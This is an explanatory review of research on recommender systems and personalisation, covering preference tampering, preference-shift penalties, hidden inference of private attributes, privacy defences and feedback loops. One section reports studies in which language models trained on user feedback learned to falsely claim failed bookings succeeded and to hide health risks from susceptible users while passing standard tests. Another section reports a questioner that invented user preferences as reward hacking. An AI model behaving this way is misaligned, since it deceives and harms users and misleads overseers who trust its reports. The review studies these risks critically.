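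The system used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it mainly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes. It used the same strategy with users who had not been in the training population.

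The opening phase resembles an onboarding interview. The system needed a profile of these users to serve them, and it could use the same profile to determine which way to steer their preferences.

However, tampering added little reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the polarising policy even though a less harmful one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a designer could have avoided tampering in this environment without losing much reward. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random recommendations also polarise some users by chance.

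The environment was very simple, and its rule for polarisation guaranteed that tampering was possible. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can discover such an opportunity without being instructed to, but not how often these opportunities arise with real audiences.

Remedies for riggable learning are hard to apply to recommender systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the counterfactual approach assumes users' hidden preferences don't affect the records the system learns from. In a recommender, preferences must affect those records, because otherwise the system could learn nothing about users' tastes from their clicks.

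### An experiment on preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much different recommenders shift people's preferences, and then to train one that shifts them less. They needed simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences.

At every step, each simulated user chose from a set of items, favouring those that matched their current tastes. Their tastes then drifted towards ones that would be convenient given what they expected the system to offer. The team adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, and the recommender could get more engagement from them.

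The team compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole session. The team scored each choice by the inner product of the item and the user's taste vector. They could therefore score the same choice against the user's current tastes, their initial tastes or the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. They called changes in taste under the random recommender "natural" shifts.

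| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system. But users' choices now had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The system had moved most users' tastes to the same small region of the map. A company that measured only engagement would have considered this a success. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

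The penalty added the other two scores to the training objective, with equal weight. Suppose the visitor's taste for spice is still 0.2, but the restaurant app has moved their price taste from −0.4 to 0.6. Restaurant B at (1, 2) now scores 1.4, and the cheap canteen at (1, −1) scores −0.4. By the visitor's initial tastes, B scores −0.6 and the canteen 0.6. If those tastes would not have changed naturally, the two added scores are the same, so the initial score counts twice. B's total is then 0.2 and the canteen's is 0.8, so the app would recommend the canteen.

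In the experiment, the penalty reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the myopic system, though, engagement was only about 8% lower, and the score by users' initial tastes was more than three times as high. The penalised system also had the highest sum of the three scores, but this is weak support for the method because the system was trained to maximise that sum.

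Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of the users learned from 10,000 recorded sessions, since a real company would not know the true rules. The penalised recommender still did well on the original simulated users, scoring 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial tastes. The learned model was less accurate for measuring damage. Under it, the unpenalised system from the main experiment scored 1.28 by initial tastes instead of the true −0.08, although the penalised system still ranked higher.

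The team states that it chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, so the increase from 5.71 to 7.49 does not estimate how much a real service could gain by steering people. The experiment shows that engagement can rise while users get less of what they originally wanted, and that a penalty can reduce the damage if the model of users is good enough.

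### Whose preferences should count?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the penalty. Using initial tastes as the baseline discourages all change, including changes people welcome, such as learning to enjoy a new cuisine. The "natural" baseline, which is how tastes would have developed without the recommender, is meant to allow for such changes.

Random recommendations are a questionable substitute for having no recommender. If 80% of a town's restaurants sell pizza, a random recommender will mostly show pizza, so the app would treat a visitor's growing fondness for it as natural. Without the app, the visitor might have asked a friend, read a guidebook or walked along the harbour. The team would have preferred a comparison with people who could consider all the available content themselves, but no such data exist.

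The app can estimate new users' initial tastes only from their answers. If photos have already made the visitor seem to like expensive restaurants more than they do, a penalty based on initial tastes will preserve that overestimate.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues generalise the problem by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. They compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which preferences they use to judge the system's actions.

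| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users do better than that |
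| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, counting one step only | Still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

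According to the paper, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the first objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Serving a user's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet. Becoming one changes his preferences, but the assistant still serves the initial ones and keeps him working as a poet although he is unhappy.

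The last objective avoids having to decide which preferences are legitimate. It accepts a policy π only if

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

for every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because his original self objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfect objective, but point out that people help each other acceptably without one. For a visitor with three nights in town, initial preferences seem the least bad objective, since there is little time for lock-in to do harm. The case for using them is much weaker for a resident who uses the app for years, and the app would need some way to recognise changes that the user welcomes.

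### Language models that learn to please particular users

Language models can also learn from users' feedback, and they have more ways to influence that feedback than a list of restaurants does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get more thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training.

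After a few rounds of training, the model reliably learned harmful ways to please these users. In one scenario, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly to hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to try it.

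The team then made the feedback in therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. The susceptible users' backgrounds described them as gullible or overdependent, which made them easier to identify, but the team found the same effect without such obvious clues.

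This is the most relevant result for systems that ask questions. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them, whereas a user who has just completed an interview has given the system that information.

The usual safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests could not distinguish the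 trained model from the original.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test the models on real users. The conversations had only one or two turns, and training over longer ones was too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The experiment measured how well the model won approval, but not whether it changed users' lasting preferences. A system rewarded for approval can gain by giving bad advice to people who already want it or by making people want it, but these are different strategies.

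*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that companies repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy. In its experiment, users manipulated the model rather than the reverse, and a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make it repeat false information to others.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. The shifts were short-term. The study supports the worry that conversation can change people's beliefs, but because the agents already had a hidden aim, it doesn't show that training on feedback produces one.

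*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends the worry to long relationships between users and personalised models. It warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards commercially or politically valuable ones and then appears to be doing what they want. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it.

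The reinforcement-learning questioner in the CAPE study is a smaller example. In a published conversation with a cooperative simulated user, all five of its questions assumed a preference or some knowledge that the user had never mentioned. One began, "You also mentioned you prefer auditory repetition". The simulated user never objected, and the system never asked about either of the user's two actual preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes the invented statements as systematic and calls them reward hacking, meaning that the system exploited a flaw in its training.

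Leading questions like these could sway a real person, though the study did not measure preference shifts. The training reward compared the final answer with a fixed list of the user's preferences, so changing the user's mind would not have increased the reward. A company that used the user's satisfaction as the reward would remove that safeguard, because a user who accepted an invented preference might be pleased to see it satisfied.

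### What is known about deployed recommenders?

Real recommenders influence people. Recommendations changed which films MovieLens members watched, and seeing predicted ratings changed the ratings people gave. Some large platforms also use methods that could give a system an incentive to steer users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems, and YouTube has experimented with longer time horizons.

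None of the studies described here shows that a deployed recommender learned to change people's tastes because doing so raised its reward. The evidence for this comes from simulations, whose designers decided how tastes respond to recommendations. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. A year later, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gave one reason for the lack of evidence. Outsiders need a company's permission to study its recommender properly, and companies rarely give it because the findings might damage their reputation.

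Users' tastes can change without a recommender's influence, and a recommender that follows the change can look as if it caused it. A company could randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon system and ask about their tastes before and after, outside the app. A larger shift among users of the long-horizon system would be evidence of influence. To show that the system had acted on an incentive to shift tastes, researchers would also need to find that it traded lower rewards early on for higher ones after the shift.

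For a new user, the more immediate risk may come from the company's testing. An app can choose questions by information gain and still ask leading ones if its designers try several wordings and keep whichever brings in the most bookings. This can happen without an algorithm that plans ahead, and the designers may not realise that the wording they kept raised bookings by changing users' answers.

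## What can the questions reveal without the user's knowledge?

A visitor's answers to a restaurant app can reveal their age, religion or politics, even if every question is about restaurants. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how a company could collect such information deliberately. Its recommender asks newcomers to rate films, supposedly to improve its suggestions, but picks the films whose ratings best reveal something the newcomer has chosen to withhold. It also gives real recommendations, so newcomers have a good reason to answer.

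### Choosing questions to identify a group

The company first needs earlier users who did state the attribute, such as their gender. From their ratings it trains the usual map of tastes, with one extra number per film for each group:

rating = u · v + z(group) + noise

Here z(group) is how much higher or lower a group rates the film than its members' taste vectors predict, and δ is half the difference between the two groups' values. δ is large for a film that men and women with similar tastes rate differently, and zero for a film they rate the same.

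When a newcomer rates a film, the system calculates how likely that rating would be from each group, averaging over the taste vectors the newcomer might have. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each group. To choose the next film, the system calculates for every candidate

expected error = average over possible ratings of [1 − probability of the likelier group after that rating]

and asks about the film with the lowest value. It repeats this until it is confident enough of the answer.

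Suppose the restaurant app is trying to find out whether the visitor is over 50, and both age groups are equally common. Restaurant F is at (0.5, 0.5) on the map, and older diners rate it 2 points higher than younger ones with the same tastes, so δ = 1. In the linear model, one answer identifies the right group with probability

Φ(δ / √(s² + σ²))

where s² and σ² are again the variances of the prediction and the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before any other questions, this comes to 79% for F. Five restaurants like F would raise it to 88%.

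If D, the very spicy restaurant, had the same age gap, one answer about it would identify the right age group only 67% of the time, because a high rating might just mean that the visitor loves spice. D is a much better first question than F for learning tastes, with an information gain of 0.80 nats compared with 0.20. An honest app would therefore ask about D first, while one built to find out ages would ask about F.

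Honest questions can also make later ones more revealing. If the app first asks about another very spicy restaurant, one with no age gap, the uncertainty about D falls from 4 to 0.8, and an answer about D then identifies the age group 77% of the time. A system that chooses each question based on earlier answers can exploit this. Bhagat and colleagues also tried a simpler method, MaxGap, which asks about films in a fixed order, starting with the largest δ.

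### Tests on recorded ratings

The team used ratings from the film sites MovieLens and Flixster and from Politics-and-TV, a survey in which Americans rated 50 television shows. For some users, it hid the attribute and replayed their existing ratings in the order each method chose.

The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the AUC that classifiers achieved with each user's complete history.

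| Data | Hidden attribute | The team's classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, about 6,000 users | Gender | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| MovieLens | Age, 35 or under against over 35 | 0.825 | 0.906 |
| Politics-and-TV, 992 users | Gender | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| Politics-and-TV | Republican or Democrat | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Flixster, about 26,000 users | Gender | 0.650 | 0.861 |

With only ten questions, Bhagat and colleagues' methods were 3–20% more accurate than the alternatives they tested. They report that after 20 films, the adaptive method came reasonably close to classifiers that used complete histories, even though about half of MovieLens users had rated more than 100 films. Flixster is probably an exception, because their classifier performed far worse than logistic regression there even with every rating.

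MaxGap did about as well as the adaptive method for gender on MovieLens and for politics on the television data. It did worst for gender on the television data, where few shows had a large gap. A company could therefore often manage with a list of questions prepared in advance.

The replay could only include films each user had already rated. Real newcomers might not know the most revealing films, so they would probably need to be shown more than 20.

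### Why good recommendations hide the purpose

Bhagat and colleagues also checked whether the hidden purpose made recommendations worse. After every ten questions, they predicted each user's ratings of ten other films. The adaptive method's errors were close to those from a random order and from entropy, a rule with no hidden purpose. MaxGap was visibly worse in only one of the five tests, for gender on the television data.

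The recommendations remain accurate because a film that reveals somebody's gender also reveals something about their tastes. The system can subtract its estimate of the group's effect and use the rest of the rating as usual. F is a poor question about taste but still provides some information, and after ten or twenty ratings the differences between question orders mostly disappear.

A newcomer also sees only one series of questions and one list of recommendations. To notice a small loss of quality, they would have to know what list other questions would have produced. The questions needn't look suspicious either, because honest selection rules also pick items for reasons users can't see. The experiment shows that the method is feasible, but the paper doesn't report any company using it.

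### What honest questions give away

An app with no hidden purpose learns the same facts by accident if tastes differ between groups. Suppose the taste for expensive restaurants averages 0.5 among older visitors and −0.5 among younger ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. Somebody who knew a visitor's taste exactly could guess their age group correctly 69% of the time. With only the visitor's answer about restaurant A, the ordinary question about prices from the earlier example, they could guess correctly 67% of the time. The app can't learn what the visitor is willing to spend without also learning something about their age.

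The entropy rule even favours revealing questions, because opinion about divisive films sometimes splits along the lines of age or gender.

In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014), Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues point out that new users who rate a batch of films reveal private attributes "indirectly and unintentionally". They cite studies that inferred attributes such as gender and age from ratings with 65–86% accuracy. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) lists similar results for other data, including 85–95% for traits predicted from Facebook likes.

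Such figures can exaggerate how much the answers reveal. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, used a version of the MovieLens data in which 72% of users are men, so guessing "man" every time would be 72% accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for men and for women, which would be 0.5 for someone who always guessed "man". Their neural network reached only 0.618 on MovieLens and 0.550 on data from the music site Last.fm. A few honest questions therefore probably give weak evidence about most people, but much stronger evidence about those whose tastes are typical of their group.

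### What language models infer from conversation

Bhagat and colleagues' method depends on data from earlier users who disclosed the attribute. A language model can make the same kind of inference from general knowledge, and a conversation gives it more information than a few ratings would.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own demographics, then asked an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, to infer three attributes from the rest. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

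When the model settled on the right gender or country, it usually did so within the first 5% of the history. For gender, these early correct guesses are weak evidence of skill, because the model tended to assume that users were men, especially if they discussed technical subjects. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An app that relied on such guesses would expose private details about some users and misclassify others.

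In Wang, Keedy and colleagues' *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a language model played 240 people seeking support, using profiles from a US health survey. Although it was instructed to treat personal information as private, a second model could recover 33–41% of the 21 attributes in each profile from one conversation. The second model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Real people may reveal more or less than a model given their profile.

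A chatbot can also steer the conversation towards what its owner wants to know. *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025) gives chatbots the task of working preset questions into chats about subjects people enjoy, and *Power of Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that adapts its approach to each user's apparent willingness to disclose private information.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this works on people. The researchers randomly assigned 502 participants to chatbots that either behaved normally or were instructed to collect personal data, and explained the full purpose only afterwards. More than 90% of those who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those offered an optional form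 that promised a more personalised chat.

Chatbots that simply kept asking for information obtained the most, but people trusted them less and gave them false answers more often. A version that responded with empathy and shared stories obtained less, though still significantly more than the normal chatbot. Participants trusted it about as much as the normal chatbot and were equally unlikely to report lying to it. As with the film questions, the purpose was harder for users to notice when the service was good.

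### Defences and their costs

Ioannidis and colleagues designed a protocol that removes the private attribute from the answers before the company sees them. The company publishes δ for each item, and the user's device subtracts δ from the rating if the user belongs to one group or adds it if they belong to the other. At restaurant F, where δ = 1, an older visitor whose rating is 1.5 and a younger visitor with the same tastes whose rating is −0.5 both send 0.5.

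If ratings follow the linear model, the adjusted answers provably contain no information about the attribute, whichever items the company chooses. No other protocol with this property estimates the user's remaining tastes more accurately, and one that disclosed less about the items would be less accurate. In tests on real ratings, attempts to infer gender, age or politics had an AUC below 0.55, and predictions became 2–5% less accurate. Some loss is expected because the company can no longer use, for example, the part of a user's taste for high prices that is correlated with age.

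The proof assumes that the company follows the protocol. A dishonest company could publish a δ of zero for F and receive the unaltered rating. *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (Benhamouda and Joye, 2018) adds that the protocol protects only attributes chosen in advance. To calculate δ, the company also has to find people willing to disclose the attribute, and it is unlikely to find them for something like drug addiction.

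Their own protocol uses encryption to let users calculate their taste vectors without revealing any ratings. The company learns only how many items each user rated, and even that can be disguised. With 100 items, ten ratings and eight dimensions, each side needed at most about two seconds of computing, and the messages totalled under 2 MB. For a thousand restaurants, the company's computation would grow about tenfold and the messages about threefold. This protocol also assumes that both sides follow the rules. Because the company never sees the answers, it can't use them to choose the next question.

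The interview can also run on the user's own device. In Lin, Wang and colleagues' *Federated Conversational Recommender System* (2025), answers stay on the device, which uploads only adjustments to the shared model, with random noise added. The noise limits how much each upload can reveal, though repeated uploads can reveal more. At the paper's setting, one upload can change the odds between two possible sets of private data by a factor of at most 1.65, so an observer who was 50% sure of a guess could become at most 62% sure.

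Lin and colleagues' system found a suitable item within 15 turns in 83.1% of simulated conversations on Last.fm data, compared with 86.6% for the best system without these protections. On Yelp data, the figures were 97.4% and 98.6%. Its conversations were about half a turn longer. More noise would improve privacy but make the shared model less accurate.

Users can also withhold or alter answers. Escobedo and colleagues removed up to 10% of the items from the profiles most typical of their users' gender, choosing the most stereotypical items. On MovieLens, the network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.566, and recommendation quality dropped by about 2%. Adding items typical of the other gender had the opposite effect, raising balanced accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.88, perhaps because the added items formed a recognisable pattern of their own. A newcomer with five answers can withhold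 few of them, since removing one removes 20% of the profile.

In conversation, it is harder to know what to withhold. In the *Beyond PII* (2025) survey, people judged whether a chatbot could work out attributes such as income or birthplace from sample messages, then rewrote the messages to try to prevent this. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that deleting explicit statements would not be enough.

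A service could instead show users what it has inferred. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, but were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. Some wanted mistakes corrected, while others accepted a correct inference but wanted to restrict who could use it. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. A company with a hidden purpose would also have no reason to display the inference it wanted to conceal.

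Auditing the questions is the most promising defence against a company that hides its purpose. Bhagat and colleagues left ways of detecting the attack to future work, but an auditor could use a test based on their model. The auditor would run many simulated newcomers through the interview and measure how well their answers predict age, gender or politics, then repeat the test using a rule with no hidden purpose, such as information gain, to choose questions from the same catalogue. Some leakage is unavoidable, so the evidence of a hidden purpose would be that the company's questions predicted these traits better than the rule's questions did, especially if they were no better at predicting tastes.

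Such an audit needs access to the live interview and a separate set of ratings from people who have disclosed the attribute. MaxGap would be fairly easy to detect because it asks everyone about the items with the largest gaps first. The adaptive method would be harder to detect because its questions vary from person to person. A pattern might appear only across thousands of sessions, which are visible to the company but not to an individual user.

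## Does learning a user's tastes lead to over-personalisation?

An app can serve people worse as it learns more about them, even if it asks honest questions and has nothing to gain from steering them. Its recommendations may become too narrow. An assistant may also use personal information where it doesn't belong, for example by mentioning a visitor's love of noodles when they ask for the nearest pharmacy. People call both problems over-personalisation, but they have different causes. Recommendations narrow because of gaps in what the system has learned, while misplaced personal information can make an answer worse even if the profile is accurate.

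### How an early answer confirms itself

In the worked example, the visitor's yes to restaurant A raised the app's estimate of their taste for high prices to 0.32 and left its estimate of their taste for spice at 0.2. Suppose restaurant B is closed this week. The app predicts an affinity of 0.64 for A, 0.40 for D (very spicy, average prices) and −0.12 for the canteen, so a greedy app recommends A. The visitor's true tastes are 1 for spice and 0.5 for high prices, so A is worth 1 to them and D is worth 2.

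The visitor has a decent dinner at A and reports it truthfully, so the prediction for A rises towards 1. Because A has no spice component, the report contains no evidence about spice, and the prediction for D stays at 0.40. The app keeps recommending A, and each dinner makes its prediction for A more certain, but the app never learns that the visitor would have liked D twice as much.

Early answers can create a feedback loop. They determine what the app shows, which limits what the user can respond to, and the responses then confirm the early answers. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same process on commercial platforms, where it confines users to a shrinking range of content and leaves much of the catalogue undiscovered. A loop can also make different people's recommendations more alike. In a toy example from *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender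 Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a film recommender that learns only from its own selections wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes. A recommender that picks films at random avoids this mistake.

How easily the app escapes the loop depends on its prior. With a prior variance of 1 for spice, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores D at 2.40 and A at 1.53, so the app tries D immediately. If the visitor's response to D is 2, the prediction for D rises to 1.68 and D ranks first.

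Now suppose past diners varied so little in their taste for spice that the app starts with a variance of 0.04. UCB then scores D at only 0.80. If the visitor's responses match their true tastes, A's score never falls below 1, so the app never tries D. Asking about D directly wouldn't help much either, because a response of 2 would raise its prediction only to 0.62, just below A's. With the standard version of UCB, whose bonus grows slowly over time, the app would eventually try D, but not during a three-night visit.

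Under that prior, the visitor's taste for spice is four standard deviations above the average, so the app assigns almost no probability to such a person before it asks the first question. A short interview leaves little chance to correct this. In the 2016 restaurant study, newcomers with rare tastes recovered from a poor start only because the system kept asking questions.

### When repeated exposure changes the user

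The visitor's tastes stayed fixed in that example. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analyse what happens when seeing an item also changes a person's interest in it. They use "filter bubble" for the limited selection a system shows, and "echo chamber" for the strengthening or weakening of interest through repeated exposure.

Let μₜ be the list of a user's interests in every item at step t. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

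lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

which means that their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, although they may return in between. They are strongly degenerate if the distance itself tends to infinity, so that they drift away for good.

Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy is certain under mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item forever. The conditions are that, for some level of interest, each showing has a chance of raising interest that is at or above that level and a chance of lowering interest that is at or below it. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that extreme interests keep becoming more extreme by at least a fixed amount on average. Under these conditions, a recommender can slow the drift but can prevent it only by limiting how often it shows each item.

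The team then simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it moved that interest the other way. UCB and Thompson sampling narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure, as did a greedy system that knew the user's interests exactly. Only random recommendations avoided this narrowing, but they still slowly changed the user's interests.

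Bandit rules offer little protection here because they explore to find what the user will click on, then exploit it. Adding a little random noise to the greedy system sped up the drift by helping the system find the items that reinforced themselves most, but adding more noise slowed the drift. The best remedies in the simulation were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items. With UCB, the drift nearly stopped when the catalogue grew in proportion to the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time.

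The theorem doesn't establish that real interests behave this way. In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes interest according to

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) × μₜ + b

With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. With k = −0.1, as for a diner who tires of ramen, it shrinks to 0.35. Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles at a stable level whenever k is between −2 and 0, so the interests of people who get bored don't degenerate. The timescale also depends on how often someone sees recommendations. At one round of five items a week, 5,000 steps would take 96 years, but somebody who watches 200 short videos a day would see the same number of items, 25,000, in about four months.

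### Exploration on large platforms

Companies find it hard to tell whether exploration is worthwhile. Showing people items they may not like often reduces engagement at first. The benefit appears later, when the system has discovered good items, and an ordinary experiment misses it because the treatment and control groups share the same catalogue. If exploration in the treatment group uncovers a popular video, the control group gets it too.

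Su and colleagues at Google solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users on one of the largest short-video platforms. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the catalogue, while a separate control group had its own videos. The system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos and stopped promoting each video after it had received a set number of positive responses. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to succeed without further help. The increase was similar whether success meant ten thousand positive responses or ten million.

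The team tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of discoverable videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is good evidence that variety matters, though adding new videos may not help as much as removing existing ones hurts. The platform also predicted satisfaction with a model based on surveys instead of asking every user.

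A third experiment ranked videos with a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. *PIE* (2023) reports a similar result from a four-week test on Facebook Watch. Exploration increased strong connections between viewers and creators by 3.50% and spread recommendations more evenly across users' interests.

These gains are modest and may do little for users whose profiles are wrong. In the three-month experiment, the system chose new videos for their similarity to what each user had already watched. It could therefore learn a lot about unfamiliar videos without testing whether the user had other interests. The Thompson sampling system's uncertainty estimates were higher for new videos, as they should be, but hardly varied with how active the user was, so it did not explore noticeably more for people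 it had little data on. Exploration that aims at engagement also ends once it finds something engaging, which may be similar to what the user already sees.

It would make more sense for the restaurant app to reserve one place on the list for a restaurant that tests an uncertain taste. If the visitor ignores D, the app has wasted only one line on the screen.

### Does personalisation narrow what people choose?

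*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the field experiment closest to cold start. The experiment included 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw ten podcasts chosen mainly from their music history, while the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

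Personalised recommendations increased streaming by 28.90%. Among people who streamed anything, the entropy of their podcast categories was 11.51% lower, meaning that individual listening was more concentrated. Diversity across the whole group rose by 5.96% because listening varied more from person to person.

The fall in individual diversity may not mean that people's habits narrowed. Most of the extra streaming came from people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and they averaged about 1.5 podcasts each. Somebody who streams a single podcast in one category has an entropy of zero, so an influx of light listeners could lower the average on its own. For this reason, Holtz and colleagues warn that the comparison is not causal. They also cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found the opposite, with recommendations leaving individual diversity unchanged or higher and reducing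 diversity across users.

Evidence from short-video services is mixed too. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users opened new accounts on the Chinese service Bilibili, and the variety of recommended videos fell as they used it. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed people's TikTok data and found narrow "micro-bubbles" within a session but a much broader range of topics over time. A study of one evening's viewing could therefore find a bubble that a study of several months would not.

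*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked how many video categories people reached over seven days. The measured gap between people who lagged behind the median user and that median stayed stable for those who watched at least three videos a day, but widened for those who watched fewer. This might mean recommender systems serve people badly when they have little data on them, but people who watch less also have fewer chances to encounter new categories.

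Some users may also want a narrow feed. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a year-long study in which new users' viewing on a large platform became less varied. More accurate personalisation did not necessarily make this worse, and users' own narrow preferences were an important factor. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, concludes that the evidence supports narrower or different exposure more than complete enclosure. Some narrowing seems common, but it is often partial and temporary, and these studies don't show how much of it users would regret.

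### Do narrower feeds change people's views?

Many people worry that filter bubbles make people more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

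In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a "slanted" system offered three videos from the same political side and one from the other, while a "balanced" system offered two from each. The slanted system moved liberals' choices 6 percentage points towards their own side and conservatives' choices 12 points towards theirs. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered could explain these shifts on its own.

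Attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the few exceptions were small, such as a shift of 0.03 among conservatives in one experiment. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. A fourth experiment, which assigned some people increasingly extreme videos to imitate a "rabbit hole", also found little sign of polarisation.

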